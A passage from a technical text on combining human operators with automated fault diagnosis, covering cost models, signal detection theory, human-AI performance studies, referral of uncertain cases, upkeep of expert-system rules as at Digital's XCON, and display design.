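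5,000 + 0.28 × (0.90 × 40,000 + 0.10 × 600,000) + 0.72 × (0.20 × 40,000) ≈ 37,600 euros

A technician who catches only 80% of the reported faults raises it to about 53,200 euros. Sending a technician breaks even at a catch rate of about 88%. Needless stops matter much less. Even a technician who made none would have to catch about 85% of the faults to be worth sending.

To compare the person, the system and the pair, the engineers also have to count the faults that the system never reports.

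| Arrangement | Expected cost per check (euros) |
|---|---|
| Nobody monitors the bearing | 12,000 |
| Technician inspects at every check, catches 90% of faults, never stops needlessly | 6,920 |
| System stops the compressor on every report | 3,320 |
| Technician inspects after each report and catches 90% | 3,160 |
| Technician inspects after each report and catches 80% | 4,220 |

The technician alone is expensive mainly because each inspection costs 5,000 euros. The choice between the system and the pair is much closer and can depend on how often faults occur, because a person's check is worth most when the system's reports are usually wrong. If faults occurred in 10% of checks, 68% of reports would be right, and sending even the better technician would cost about 72,700 euros per report, compared with 40,000 for an immediate stop. If faults occurred in 0.5% of checks, sending the same technician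 would cost about 20,700 euros per report.

Engineers will struggle to measure a catch rate precisely enough. If the technician catches 18 of 20 reported faults in a trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 97%, and the break-even point is well inside that range. At the invented rates, collecting those 20 faults would take more than 1,000 checks. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, quotes Sheridan as saying that the data for comparing people with machines depend on context and are mostly unavailable. Inagaki adds that a person who is better at a task may not stay better after long hours or under time pressure.

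An average is also the wrong measure for some decisions. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a plant may need one of them if a single failure could kill someone.

### An alert that is almost always right

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli cheese factory where an alert appears when a milk tank is empty. The operator responds by pressing a button that flushes the tank with detergent. Occasionally the tank's sensor short-circuits and sets off the alert while there is still milk inside. Flushing then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can climb a ladder and look first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty.

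Each of the 30 tanks runs empty about 4.8 times a day, and one sensor fails about once a month, so 99.975% of the alerts are right. The operators estimated that they could correctly tell from memory 90% of the time whether a tank was empty. If an operator believes there is still milk in the tank, the probability that the alert is false rises from 0.025% to about 0.22%. Flushing at once then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, against about 748 for climbing up to look. Looking first would have a lower expected cost only if the chance of a false alert were above 13%, so the operator should always comply with the alert.

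However, the 90% is an average over everything an operator might remember. Someone who filled the tank half an hour ago, when the milk usually lasts four hours, has much more reason to doubt the alert. If the factory recorded each filling, a rule could compare the time of the alert with the time of the last filling, so nobody would have to climb a ladder.

### Two decision makers in series

At both the compressor and the dairy, a person acts after an automatic alert. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this arrangement as two decision makers in series. An automatic monitor raises an alarm when the evidence for a fault passes a threshold. The person examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. The monitor and the person each work from a noisy signal, and the two signals partly overlap.

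Suppose first that the technician's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The pair then stops the compressor for 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the faults and for 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the healthy bearings. The technician prevents most of the needless stops but also rejects some faults the system found. The faults the system missed go undetected because nobody inspects the bearing without a report.

The right threshold depends on who acts on the alarm. Lowering it catches more faults but also produces more false reports. The next table shows three settings for the same compressor system, again with invented figures and the technician who catches 90%. It uses the standard assumption of signal detection theory that the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy bearings and one for faulty ones.

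| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Reports per 1,000 checks | System alone (euros per check) | System and technician (euros per check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 37 | 2,800 | 3,360 |
| 5% | 95% | 68 | 3,320 | 3,160 |
| 10% | 98% | 118 | 4,970 | 3,520 |

At the middle setting, sending the technician saves 160 euros per check, but the plant could save 520 euros by raising the threshold and sending nobody. If it raised the threshold and still sent the technician, the technician and the system together would do worse than the system alone, because nearly half the reports would be right and wrongly rejecting one could wreck a shaft.

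Sorkin and Woods reached the same conclusion more generally. Designers usually set the threshold for the automatic monitor's own best balance of hits and false alarms, but this is not the best setting for the monitor and the person together. Their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the way the person monitors.

The threshold also affects the technician's workload. The lowest threshold in the table produces 118 reports per 1,000 checks, more than three times as many as the highest. If so many inspections reduced the technician's catch rate to 80%, the cost at that setting would rise from 3,520 to about 4,610 euros. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the automatic monitor to the operator's workload.

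A more skilled technician would also change the result. One who caught 95% of the reported faults and stopped needlessly in only 10% of the false reports would bring the cost at the middle setting down to about 2,430 euros, which the system alone cannot match at any threshold. Deciding on a human check without knowing how well the available people can do it is therefore risky.

### When both share a blind spot

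The technician's check is less useful if it relies on the same evidence as the system. If the temperature probe has drifted and reads too high, a technician who looks only at the screen sees the same high temperature and agrees with the report. If this happens every time, each report costs 45,000 euros (40,000 for the stop and 5,000 for an inspection that changed nothing). A loose vibration sensor instead hides the fault from everyone who depends on its readings.

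There is a theoretical limit on what two sources of evidence can achieve together. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity, or how well someone can separate faulty from healthy cases, by a number called d′. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the limit for a person and an automatic system:

d′(pair) ≤ √(d′(person)² + d′(system)²)

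The system in the example has a d′ of about 3.3 and the technician about 2.1, so the limit for the two combined is about 3.9. That would allow a hit rate of 97.5% with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. They can reach this limit only if their errors are independent and the technician weighs both sources perfectly, which is not possible with a simple choice between accepting and rejecting.

Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, compared the problem to equipment reliability, where engineers distinguish redundant from diverse designs. An operator who makes a separate diagnosis from the same data and compares it with the system's adds redundancy, which helps against slips and memory lapses. A technician who checks the machine with a hand-held vibration meter adds diversity, and can also discover that the fixed sensor is loose.

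*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where people and AI systems may share errors because they rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. In a factory, the shared source could be a maintenance manual. If the manual gives the wrong clearance for a bearing, a knowledge base built from it and a technician trained on it will both be wrong.

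People may not notice that they and the system are relying on the same evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. When both readings rest on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

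### Experiments on joint performance

Most tests of people working with AI come from outside industry. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well the person did alone, the AI system did alone and the two did together. The results are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

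| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI system was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

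On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the person or the system was better alone. The gain for creating content could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decisions is statistically significant. Fault diagnosis and quality inspection are mostly decisions between set options.

In one set of experiments in the review, people working with an AI system beat the system alone only on the task where they were already better than it. The system was right 73% of the time both at recognising birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% on the birds alone and 90% with the system. On the hotel reviews they scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, still below the system's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust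 their own answer. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in advisory mode.

This historical baseline has weaknesses as a guide for factories. Many participants were students or online workers doing short tasks. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one plant. Most scores counted every mistake equally, whereas a missed fault in the compressor costs 15 times as much as a needless stop. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare, very costly errors, even when their average accuracy is lower. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss against the better of the two disappears when the analysis covers only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

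Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same loss with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which examined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the first review. Pairs of a person and an AI system again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI system alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

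The new review excludes rule-based decision aids, so its results are more relevant to a maintenance assistant like Bosch's than to the compressor's three rules. In that review, results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The newer finding supports dividing a decision into tasks, but the experiments with divided work may also differ from the others in other ways.

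Industrial trials often do not measure whether decisions improve. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot arm with a camera that inspects kitchen-appliance panels on a working line at the Silverline factory. The station went from three operators to one, its resource efficiency rose from 0.75 to 0.88, and the remaining operator looked at the parts 82% less often. These figures measure savings in labour and visual effort, not whether fewer faulty panels leave the factory. An operator who looks less also has less independent evidence for catching the camera's mistakes. Several operators were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

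A plant that runs several programs in sequence also needs to know what each one adds. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) sets up a laboratory comparison between two groups of people who decide on stock orders. One group receives advice directly from an optimisation program, and the other receives that advice after it has passed through a language model. Any difference between the groups measures the language model's contribution when a person makes the final decision. The same design would work for a language model that rewrites the compressor's fault reports.

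### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

If the system gives a probability of a fault for each report, the plant can use the expected-cost formula to decide which reports justify an inspection, instead of inspecting all or none of them.

If this probability is q, letting the compressor run has an expected cost of 600,000 × q euros, while stopping it costs 40,000 euros. Using the same figures as before, sending the technician who catches 90% has an expected cost of 13,000 + 88,000 × q euros. Inspection is the cheapest choice when q is between about 2.5% and 31%. Below that range the compressor should keep running, and above it the system should stop the machine without waiting for the technician.

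Asking a person is useful when the answer is likely to improve the decision. If the probability of a fault is 10%, for example, inspection costs 21,800 euros, compared with 40,000 for stopping the machine and 60,000 for letting it run. A case with a 50% probability is as uncertain as possible, but it falls outside the range where inspection is worthwhile. Inspection would cost 57,000 euros because the technician might wrongly reject a real fault.

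The range also depends on the technician. With a catch rate of 80%, it shrinks to between about 3% and 19%, so an overloaded technician should receive fewer cases. Kaza and colleagues' rule accounts for this. For each permitted number of referrals, their program uses the person's error rates at that workload to calculate how much the expected cost of each case would fall if the person decided instead of the system. It selects the cases with the largest savings, then chooses the number of referrals with the largest total saving.

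They tested the rule on a simulated radar screen, where participants had two minutes to classify objects as hostile or harmless using a decision tree. Following the tree perfectly would give a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, but each object took 9 to 15 seconds, so people could not finish the larger batches properly. In the main experiment, 14 participants received some batches chosen by the rule and others in which the program picked seven objects at random. The rule produced significantly lower costs. In computer simulations, its costs were at least 15% lower than those of random referral in all 25 settings.

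The test favoured the rule in some respects. Participants never saw the system's own judgement, so they could not rely on it too much or too little. The earlier experiment that measured people's error rates dropped 10 of its 28 participants for completing less than 55% of their tasks, so it may understate the effect of a heavy workload.

Splitting cases by confidence also did well in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people rating answers with and without AI help. The combined ratings were 90.3% accurate, compared with 82.7% for people without help. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, since the first figure uses majority votes and the second uses individual ratings. Unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in one round of the study to 82.7% in a later one, by which time AI help no longer improved people's work on the cases left to them. A plant would therefore have to measure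 its technicians' accuracy again as they gain experience.

Like other automation, referral leaves people with the harder decisions, as *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* notes. A catch rate measured on all reports may therefore be too high for the reports the rule selects.

### When the system's confidence is wrong

In the radar experiment, the probabilities were accurate because the researchers took them from their own simulation, but a plant has no such guarantee. Suppose the system gives a 1% probability of a fault to a group of cases where the true probability is 10%. Under the rule, the compressor keeps running at an expected cost of 60,000 euros per case, when an inspection would have reduced that to 21,800 euros. Nobody notices the mistake at the time because these cases never reach a person.

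Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, used the term "calibration" for how well such expectations match the truth. Both people and machines can act with certainty and be wrong. Sheridan noted that if a model gives a possibility zero probability, later evidence cannot raise it under the usual rules of probability. A knowledge base with no rule for the unexplained 140 Hz peak has a similar limitation, because it cannot consider the fault that causes the peak. If a referral rule treats the system's silence as confidence, the case will not reach the one person who might recognise the fault.

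The confidence values of expert systems can also look more exact than they are. Woods warned that many of these values only rank possible answers, although the screen presents them as measurements. A value of 0.8 may mean only that a fault is more likely than one with 0.4, not that it is twice as likely. Cut-offs such as 2.5% and 31% are meaningless on a scale that only ranks answers.

For referral, a system's confidence needs to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI systems that were all right 66% of the time but differed in the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. When this chance was 10 percentage points higher, the gain from combining person and system, compared with the better of the two alone, was about 2 points larger. Two diagnosis systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how much they help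 a technician.

Engineers can check calibration by collecting all the followed-up reports to which the system gave a probability of about 20% and counting how many turned out to be faults. The silent cases are harder to check. At the invented rates, the system misses one fault per 1,000 checks, so a technician who inspected a random 1% of the silent cases would find a missed fault about once in every 100,000 system checks. Engineers will learn more by reviewing the system's earlier readings whenever a bearing fails in service or a fitter finds damage during routine maintenance. If the system had given those bearings a very low probability of a fault, the engineers should widen the range of cases that go to a person until they have found the cause.

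## Keeping the stored knowledge correct

When a bearing fails after the system gave a fault a low probability, the cause may be a wrong rule, a missing rule or a limit that no longer suits the machine. Somebody then has to find the error and correct it without breaking anything else. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account of expert systems at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, Polit thought this upkeep was probably the largest cost of such a system.

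The work is divided among four roles. Experts, such as experienced fitters, know how the equipment behaves. A knowledge engineer questions them and turns their answers into rules, often with specialized software tools, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe in *Expert Systems*. Users report conclusions that look wrong. The knowledge owner approves changes and is responsible for the contents of the knowledge base. In a small plant one person may hold two of these roles, but nobody should approve a rule that only they have checked.

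### One rule, from complaint to release

The compressor's rule R2, which reports advancing damage when a damaged bearing runs hot, gives a false warning after every greasing. Suppose an operator rejects one of these warnings and types "greased this morning" as the reason. The numbers in this example are invented.

The knowledge engineer first checks that the rule is at fault, since a drifting temperature probe would produce the same complaint. The readings are correct, so the engineer shows the case to a fitter, who explains that the warmth lasts up to four hours. The knowledge base has no record of greasing, so the engineer links it to the maintenance log and adds a condition to the rule:

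```
R2a  IF   the outer ring is damaged
     AND  bearing temperature has exceeded 85 °C for 30 minutes
     AND  the log shows no greasing in the last 4 hours
     THEN the damage is advancing
```

If the fitter forgets to log a greasing, R2a behaves like the old rule and gives a false warning, which is the less serious kind of mistake.

The engineer then runs the old and new rules on 40 past cases with known outcomes. Vibration was above 7 mm/s in all of them, so every report of advancing damage led to a recommendation to stop.

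| Version | Advancing damage found (12 cases) | Needless stops (28 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | 12 | 6 |
| R2a | 11 | 1 |
| R2a and R2b | 12 | 2 |

R2a prevents five needless stops, worth 200,000 euros at the earlier prices. However, it misses a bearing that failed two hours after a greasing, and a failure costs 560,000 euros more than a stop. In that case vibration had climbed quickly, so the engineer writes another rule:

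```
R2b  IF   the outer ring is damaged
     AND  bearing temperature has exceeded 85 °C for 30 minutes
     AND  the log shows greasing in the last 4 hours
     AND  vibration has risen by more than 1 mm/s since greasing
     THEN the damage is advancing
```

The last row of the table is biased in favor of this version, because the engineer wrote R2b after seeing the case it had to catch. The owner therefore runs both rules alongside the old one for a month, with their output hidden, before approving the release. The owner also records the complaint, the fitter's explanation, the test results and the date, and keeps R2 so that the plant can go back to it. In some industries the law requires such records.

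### XCON at Digital

The best-documented case of this work is XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed under the name R1. Digital let customers choose their computers' parts, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. About 420 components were available for the VAX-11/780, and a person configuring the machine needed to know roughly eight properties of each.

Technical editors did this job in the assembly plants. They checked that an order was complete, worked out where each part would go and drew diagrams for the technicians who built the machine. According to Polit, this checking had become a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate it had failed.

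McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes how the program handled an order. It first looked for missing or incompatible parts, such as components that needed different voltages. It then filled the processor cabinets, placed the remaining circuit boards in their boxes, assigned connection panels, laid out the floor and chose the cables. At each step, a rule that matched the situation extended the configuration, and the program rarely had to undo earlier steps. One rule, for example, put an available power supply into a cabinet beside the module that needed it. Another applied only if the module was a unibus adaptor, and also added a special regulator. When both rules applied, the program used the more specific one, so engineers could add an exception without changing the general rule. The compressor's simpler inference engine does not allow this.

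### Getting the rules out of the experts

McDermott spent five or six days learning the task and read two configuration manuals. By April 1979 he had a prototype of about 250 rules that could configure simple orders. Digital's experts found it easy to describe the normal procedure. When he pressed them for exceptions, they typically assured him that they had told him everything relevant.

McDermott then showed the experts configurations that the program had produced. They would "look at me strangely", he wrote, and ask how the program could have done that. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once somebody explained them. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules, and McDermott wrote in *The Formative Years* that it had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

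He suspected that experts find it very hard to recall the conditions on an action when given only the action. The fitter at the compressor may be unable to say when a hot bearing doesn't matter, yet explain at once what is wrong with a warning that appeared after a greasing. If this is right, interviews alone will leave large gaps, and a plant should show its experts a draft system's mistakes on real cases as early as possible.

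When an expert rejected a configuration, McDermott found the rule responsible and asked the expert what they would have done instead and how they would have known to do it. If the program already had the information needed, he copied the rule and added a condition. If not, he also had to write rules to fetch it, much as the compressor's engineer had to connect the maintenance log.

Experts from Digital's different computer groups sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, and resolving these disagreements also improved the machines that Digital shipped. A knowledge engineer who adopts one expert's answer loses that benefit. It is more useful to find an order for which their answers produce different machines, ask both experts to explain their choices, and have the owner record the decision.

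### Reviewing the output

In October and November 1979, six experts checked the program's configurations for the 50 most recent orders. They needed eight hours for the first order, two for the second and about one for each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than people normally worked out by hand. Digital decided the program was good enough for regular use.

In January 1980 the technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became the program's "supervisor" and began checking each diagram before it went to the technicians. Errors in component descriptions went to an engineer at Digital, and faulty rules were left until McDermott's monthly visit. Digital later introduced a form for reporting problems, and McDermott considered this reporting an extremely valuable way to find gaps in the program's knowledge.

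Fifty orders were a small test for a program with so many exceptions. In a separate analysis of 20 orders, McDermott found that about a third of the rules were used in every order and another third were never used. A fault in one of the unused rules could have gone unnoticed. Engineers who test a knowledge base on past cases should therefore also count the rules that no test case uses and write cases for them.

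### How the rule base grew

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its configurations |
| June 1980 | 500 | A rewrite had removed duplicate and unnecessary rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | Users had reported errors and asked for new features |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | The program covered all VAX-11 models made in the United States |
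| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year |

The rewrite in 1980 took four people about four months of work in total. Adding rules one at a time had left some cases in which many rules did the job of one. The experts had also sworn that they had supplied all the knowledge for two subtasks, so McDermott had written these as fixed procedures. They were wrong, and the new version replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

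The developers added 350 rules in the second half of 1980. Only about 100 of them supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing, and the other 250 gave the program new abilities. For example, about 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the program always added the missing parts, as its developers had intended. But the plants assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they could not build from the program's diagrams. McDermott and two Digital employees had to make the program configure such orders a second time without the additions. Testing the rules against expert opinion had not revealed the problem, because the configurations were correct.

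McDermott and Steele's *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints* describes a program that produced reasonable configurations but could not change its decisions when people told it about a particular customer's needs. Adding about 100 rules allowed it to do so.

The work also moved to other people. Digital planned a group of 12 for the first year: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain the rules and three to organise the flow of information between departments. The rule maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language. Polit reports that most of the group had no expertise in AI and needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over the system. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

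People still checked diagrams, contacted customers about missing parts, assembled the machines and supplied details of the rooms that would house them. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON eventually configured almost every Digital computer, so the program took over most of the technical editors' routine work.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON's performance was still satisfactory, but its rules were becoming harder to change. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, maintainers must change about 12 every working day. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make the rules easier to change. According to Wright (1993), XCON's most serious drawback was the effort needed to keep its rules current, consistent and valid.

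### What "accuracy" counted

Writers often say that XCON was 95 to 98% accurate and saved Digital 25 million dollars a year. Both figures usually refer to about 1986. The developers' early papers predate these results, so they cannot confirm them, but they show how much an accuracy figure depends on what people count.

| Period | Result | What people counted |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 1979 | 12 mistakes in 50 orders | Every mistake that six experts found |
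| Up to April 1980 | 9 rejected out of more than 300, or about 97% accepted | Configurations acceptable to experts |
| May to December 1980 | Problem reports on about 40% of orders | Orders that plant staff believed were wrong |

The 97% is within the range people quote. But a few months later, plant staff were sending in forms for about two in five orders. Digital had expected at least 90% of configurations to be right, and McDermott writes that many people were disturbed by the results. In his view, the program was still inexperienced because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. More plants had also begun to use it, and orders had become more complex.

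The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes made in typing the order, and complaints in which the program was right. If each report concerned a different order and had one cause, each class covers about 8% of orders. Counting only faults in the rules then gives an accuracy of about 84%. Including faults in the component data lowers it to 76%, and treating every report as an error lowers it to 60%. The 84% would be misleading in the plant, because an assembly technician cares about every cause of a wrong machine, including typing mistakes.

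The savings figure has less support. Neither McDermott's history nor Polit's article gives an estimate in dollars. People usually attribute the $25 million to faster assembly and to giving fewer free parts to customers whose orders had gone wrong. Such savings are plausible, but a net figure would have to subtract the cost of the maintenance group and its training.

McDermott thought that some of the program's supporters at Digital did not realise that, like human experts, it would always make some mistakes. He was unsure whether a large company would be emotionally prepared to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

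### How rules go out of date

A correct rule can become wrong without anyone editing it. This happened at Digital because its products changed. Wright cites the company's estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year.

In a process plant the equipment changes more slowly, but the effect can be harder to see. Suppose a fitter replaces the compressor's nine-ball bearing with an eight-ball one of otherwise similar proportions. By the formula for the outer ring, damage now produces

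(8/2) × 50 × (1 − 0.2) = 160 knocks a second

Rule R1 still checks for a peak within 2% of 180, so the system will report nothing while the new bearing wears out, and nobody will complain about the rule until something breaks.

Changes in raw materials can have the same effect. A furnace setting that suits one ore may be wrong for the next shipment, and a camera may reject good parts if its limit for paint defects was set before the supplier changed a pigment.

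Engineers can prevent some of these errors by storing facts about the equipment apart from the rules. XCON kept its component descriptions in a database, so a new disk drive of a familiar kind might need only a new entry. If the compressor's knowledge base stored the number of balls and calculated the frequency, the fitter would only have to enter the new part. If an engineer chose a limit by judgement, such as 85 °C, the rule should list the parts and materials that the limit depends on. Buying a different grease can then start a review.

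### Drafting rules from manuals

Language models can reduce the work of writing rules by drafting them from existing documents. Many troubleshooting guides are flowcharts, so a program that reads only the words loses the arrows that connect an answer to the next step. Gil de Avalle, Maruster and Emmanouilidis (2026) worked on extracting procedures from industrial troubleshooting guides with models that process both images and text.

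Even a low error rate per step can leave errors in many procedures. If a model extracts each step correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all of a 20-step procedure right only 67% of the time. Even at 99.5% per step, about one such procedure in ten will contain an error. These rates are illustrative, and a plant has to measure its own on a sample of its guides.

Some errors matter far more than others. A misspelt part name is a nuisance, but if the model swaps the "yes" and "no" branches after a pressure test, a technician may open a casing under pressure. Language models have trouble with such reversals, as De Silva and colleagues found when they inverted the conditions in their questions.

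A technician who knows the machine has to check each procedure the model extracts from the manual before anyone uses it. The technician should go through the manual and confirm that every step appears in the extracted version. A reviewer who starts from the extracted version may find all its steps in the manual and still miss one that the model left out, such as the instruction to isolate the motor. The knowledge engineer can check the logic, for instance that every branch leads somewhere, and the owner decides whether to release the procedure. For steps that protect people, a second technician should repeat the comparison with the manual.

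Even perfect extraction captures only what somebody has written down. McDermott found that much of the knowledge for configuring a VAX was not in any document, and most of the program's rules came after he had read the manuals. A plant can use a model to write the first draft, but it will still need experts to criticise the results on real cases.

### Signs of decay

An owner can detect many outdated rules from records that the plant already keeps.

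| Sign | Measurement | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operators repeatedly override one rule | Share of its recommendations that they refuse, with their reasons | A missing exception, such as recent greasing |
| No rule covers a case | Share of confirmed faults for which the system reported nothing | A new kind of fault or a changed part |
| Documents conflict | Number of settings for which two current documents give different values | An old manual that nobody has withdrawn |
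| Equipment has changed since the last review | Share of rules that depend on a replaced part | Purchases that the owner never heard about |
| Corrections take longer | Median days from a report to a tested release | Too few maintainers, or rules that have become hard to change |

The owner should compare how often operators override each rule. If operators refuse one recommendation in ten on average but eight in ten from R2, R2 probably needs attention. Override rates also reflect how far people rely on the system, so the owner has to read the operators' reasons for refusing before changing anything. Operators may be refusing a correct rule because each stop makes them miss their production target.

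A fall in the number of reports may mean that the rules have improved, or that people have given up reporting because nobody answered. The owner can tell the difference by having an expert check a small random sample of cases each month, whether or not anyone complained. The owner should also ask an expert before deleting rules that never apply, because some refer to equipment the plant has sold, but others cover rare and dangerous faults.

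These measurements also help the plant estimate its staffing needs. If a knowledge base has 400 rules, a quarter of them need changing each year, and each change takes a day and a half, the work takes 150 days, or most of one person's working year. A plant that cannot spare that person should store rules for fewer machines.

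## Choosing between an answer, a critique and organised information

Once the rules are correct, the designer still has to choose what the operator sees. The system can give a diagnosis, comment on the operator's diagnosis, or arrange the evidence and show the likely result of each choice. One knowledge base can support all three, but the operator's task differs in each.

### Three screens for one compressor

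Suppose a fitter greases the compressor's suspect bearing at 06:10. By 08:00 the bearing has been above 85 °C for 40 minutes, vibration has risen from 6.4 to 7.8 mm/s, and the spectrum still peaks at 181 Hz. The operator thinks the grease explains the heat and wants to keep the machine running. These readings are invented, like the earlier ones.

An answer is a single line:

```
Outer-ring damage, advancing. Recommend stopping to inspect.
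```

For a critique, the operator first enters a diagnosis and a plan:

```
You entered:       bearing warm after greasing; keep running
Evidence for:      greasing logged at 06:10
Evidence against:  vibration up 1.4 mm/s since greasing
                   peak at 181 Hz, which greasing does not cause
Check first:       standby compressor is dismantled
```

Organised information contains no diagnosis:

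```
                      06:00   07:00   08:00   Limits
Vibration (mm/s)        6.4     7.1     7.8   7 advice, 11 power cut
Temperature (°C)         70      83      88   85
Outer-ring peak         yes     yes     yes
06:10  Bearing greased
Stop now:      production halts; standby compressor dismantled
Keep running:  at this rate, vibration reaches 11 at about 12:30
```

An operator can read the system's answer in seconds and follow it with little knowledge, but needs much more knowledge to notice when it is wrong. Answers suit familiar faults and crews with little time.

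A critique needs an operator who can form a diagnosis and has time to type it in. The system does not show its conclusion until then, so it cannot influence the operator's diagnosis. This suits an experienced operator who faces an expensive decision and has half an hour to make it.

The organised display requires the most interpretation from its user, who has to know, for example, that vibration should not keep climbing after greasing. However, it can help when no rule applies. For the unexplained 140 Hz peak, the answer screen would be blank and the critique would contain no objection, but a plot of the whole spectrum would show the peak.

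Critiques also need a larger knowledge base. The program looks up the signs that the operator's explanation should produce, compares each with the readings and lists the mismatches. It then looks up what the planned action requires. The compressor's rules describe bearing damage, so the knowledge engineer would have to add the effects of greasing on temperature, vibration and the spectrum. If the program has no entry for an explanation, it should display a message saying so, because an operator could mistake an empty list of objections for approval.

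The forecast on the third screen assumes that vibration will keep rising at the observed rate of 0.7 mm/s per hour. At that rate, the remaining 3.2 mm/s would take about 4.6 hours. Bearing damage can speed up, so the power may go off well before 12:30. A designer who shows consequences therefore also has to show the assumption behind them.

### Woods's machine expert

In 1985 Woods, then at Westinghouse's research centre, examined what happens when designers build a system only to give answers. His example was a hypothetical "machine expert", and he left readers to judge how many real expert systems resembled it. Its designers concentrate on getting it to produce solutions that are usually correct. The user starts a session, the program determines which data it needs, and the user supplies them. The program then gives a solution, which the user accepts or overrides, perhaps after asking for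 a justification.

On the compressor, the program might prompt the operator for the oil pressure and then for the casing temperature at the drive end. The operator walks to the gauge, comes back and types in a number without knowing which fault the program is testing for. Woods objected that such a design uses the person as an interface between the program and its surroundings. The person gathers data for the program and filters out its poor solutions, but an hour spent fetching numbers does little to prepare them to judge those solutions.

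In 1985 researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. Woods wondered whether users could rely on superficial clues, such as an answer that looks odd for that type of problem, or on their memory of when the machine usually goes wrong. He also feared that people who stopped diagnosing would lose the skill they need to spot a bad diagnosis. Commercial pressure made filtering harder. Woods had met developers who were reluctant to show users a series of rule traces because competitors could use them to build a similar product.

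The problem is at its worst in a circuit design example that Woods took from a 1984 essay by Finegold. The engineer either does the whole layout or leaves it all to the program. If the program leaves five wires unconnected, the engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put the components where it did. The engineer must therefore rethink the layout from the beginning, even though the program has done most of the work.

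Developers often blamed users for refusing to accept a system's correct answers. Woods cites a medical proposal to let physicians enter facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. He thought refusals were more often a symptom of bad design. The operator who kept rejecting the compressor's warnings after greasing is an example, since letting the operator enter "greased" in a field the program ignored would have left the faulty rule in place. A user who can only accept or reject an answer may also be responsible for a decision without having real authority over it.

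Woods proposed judging the person and the machine as one system, which should perform better than either could alone. His work with Sorkin on decision makers in series had led him to see the machine's output as evidence for the person to weigh. A designer should therefore find out which part of the present work goes wrong before choosing a tool. If people forget steps or work inconsistently, a second diagnosis may help. If they overlook relevant readings, they need a display that highlights them. If they settle on one explanation too early, they need help considering others.

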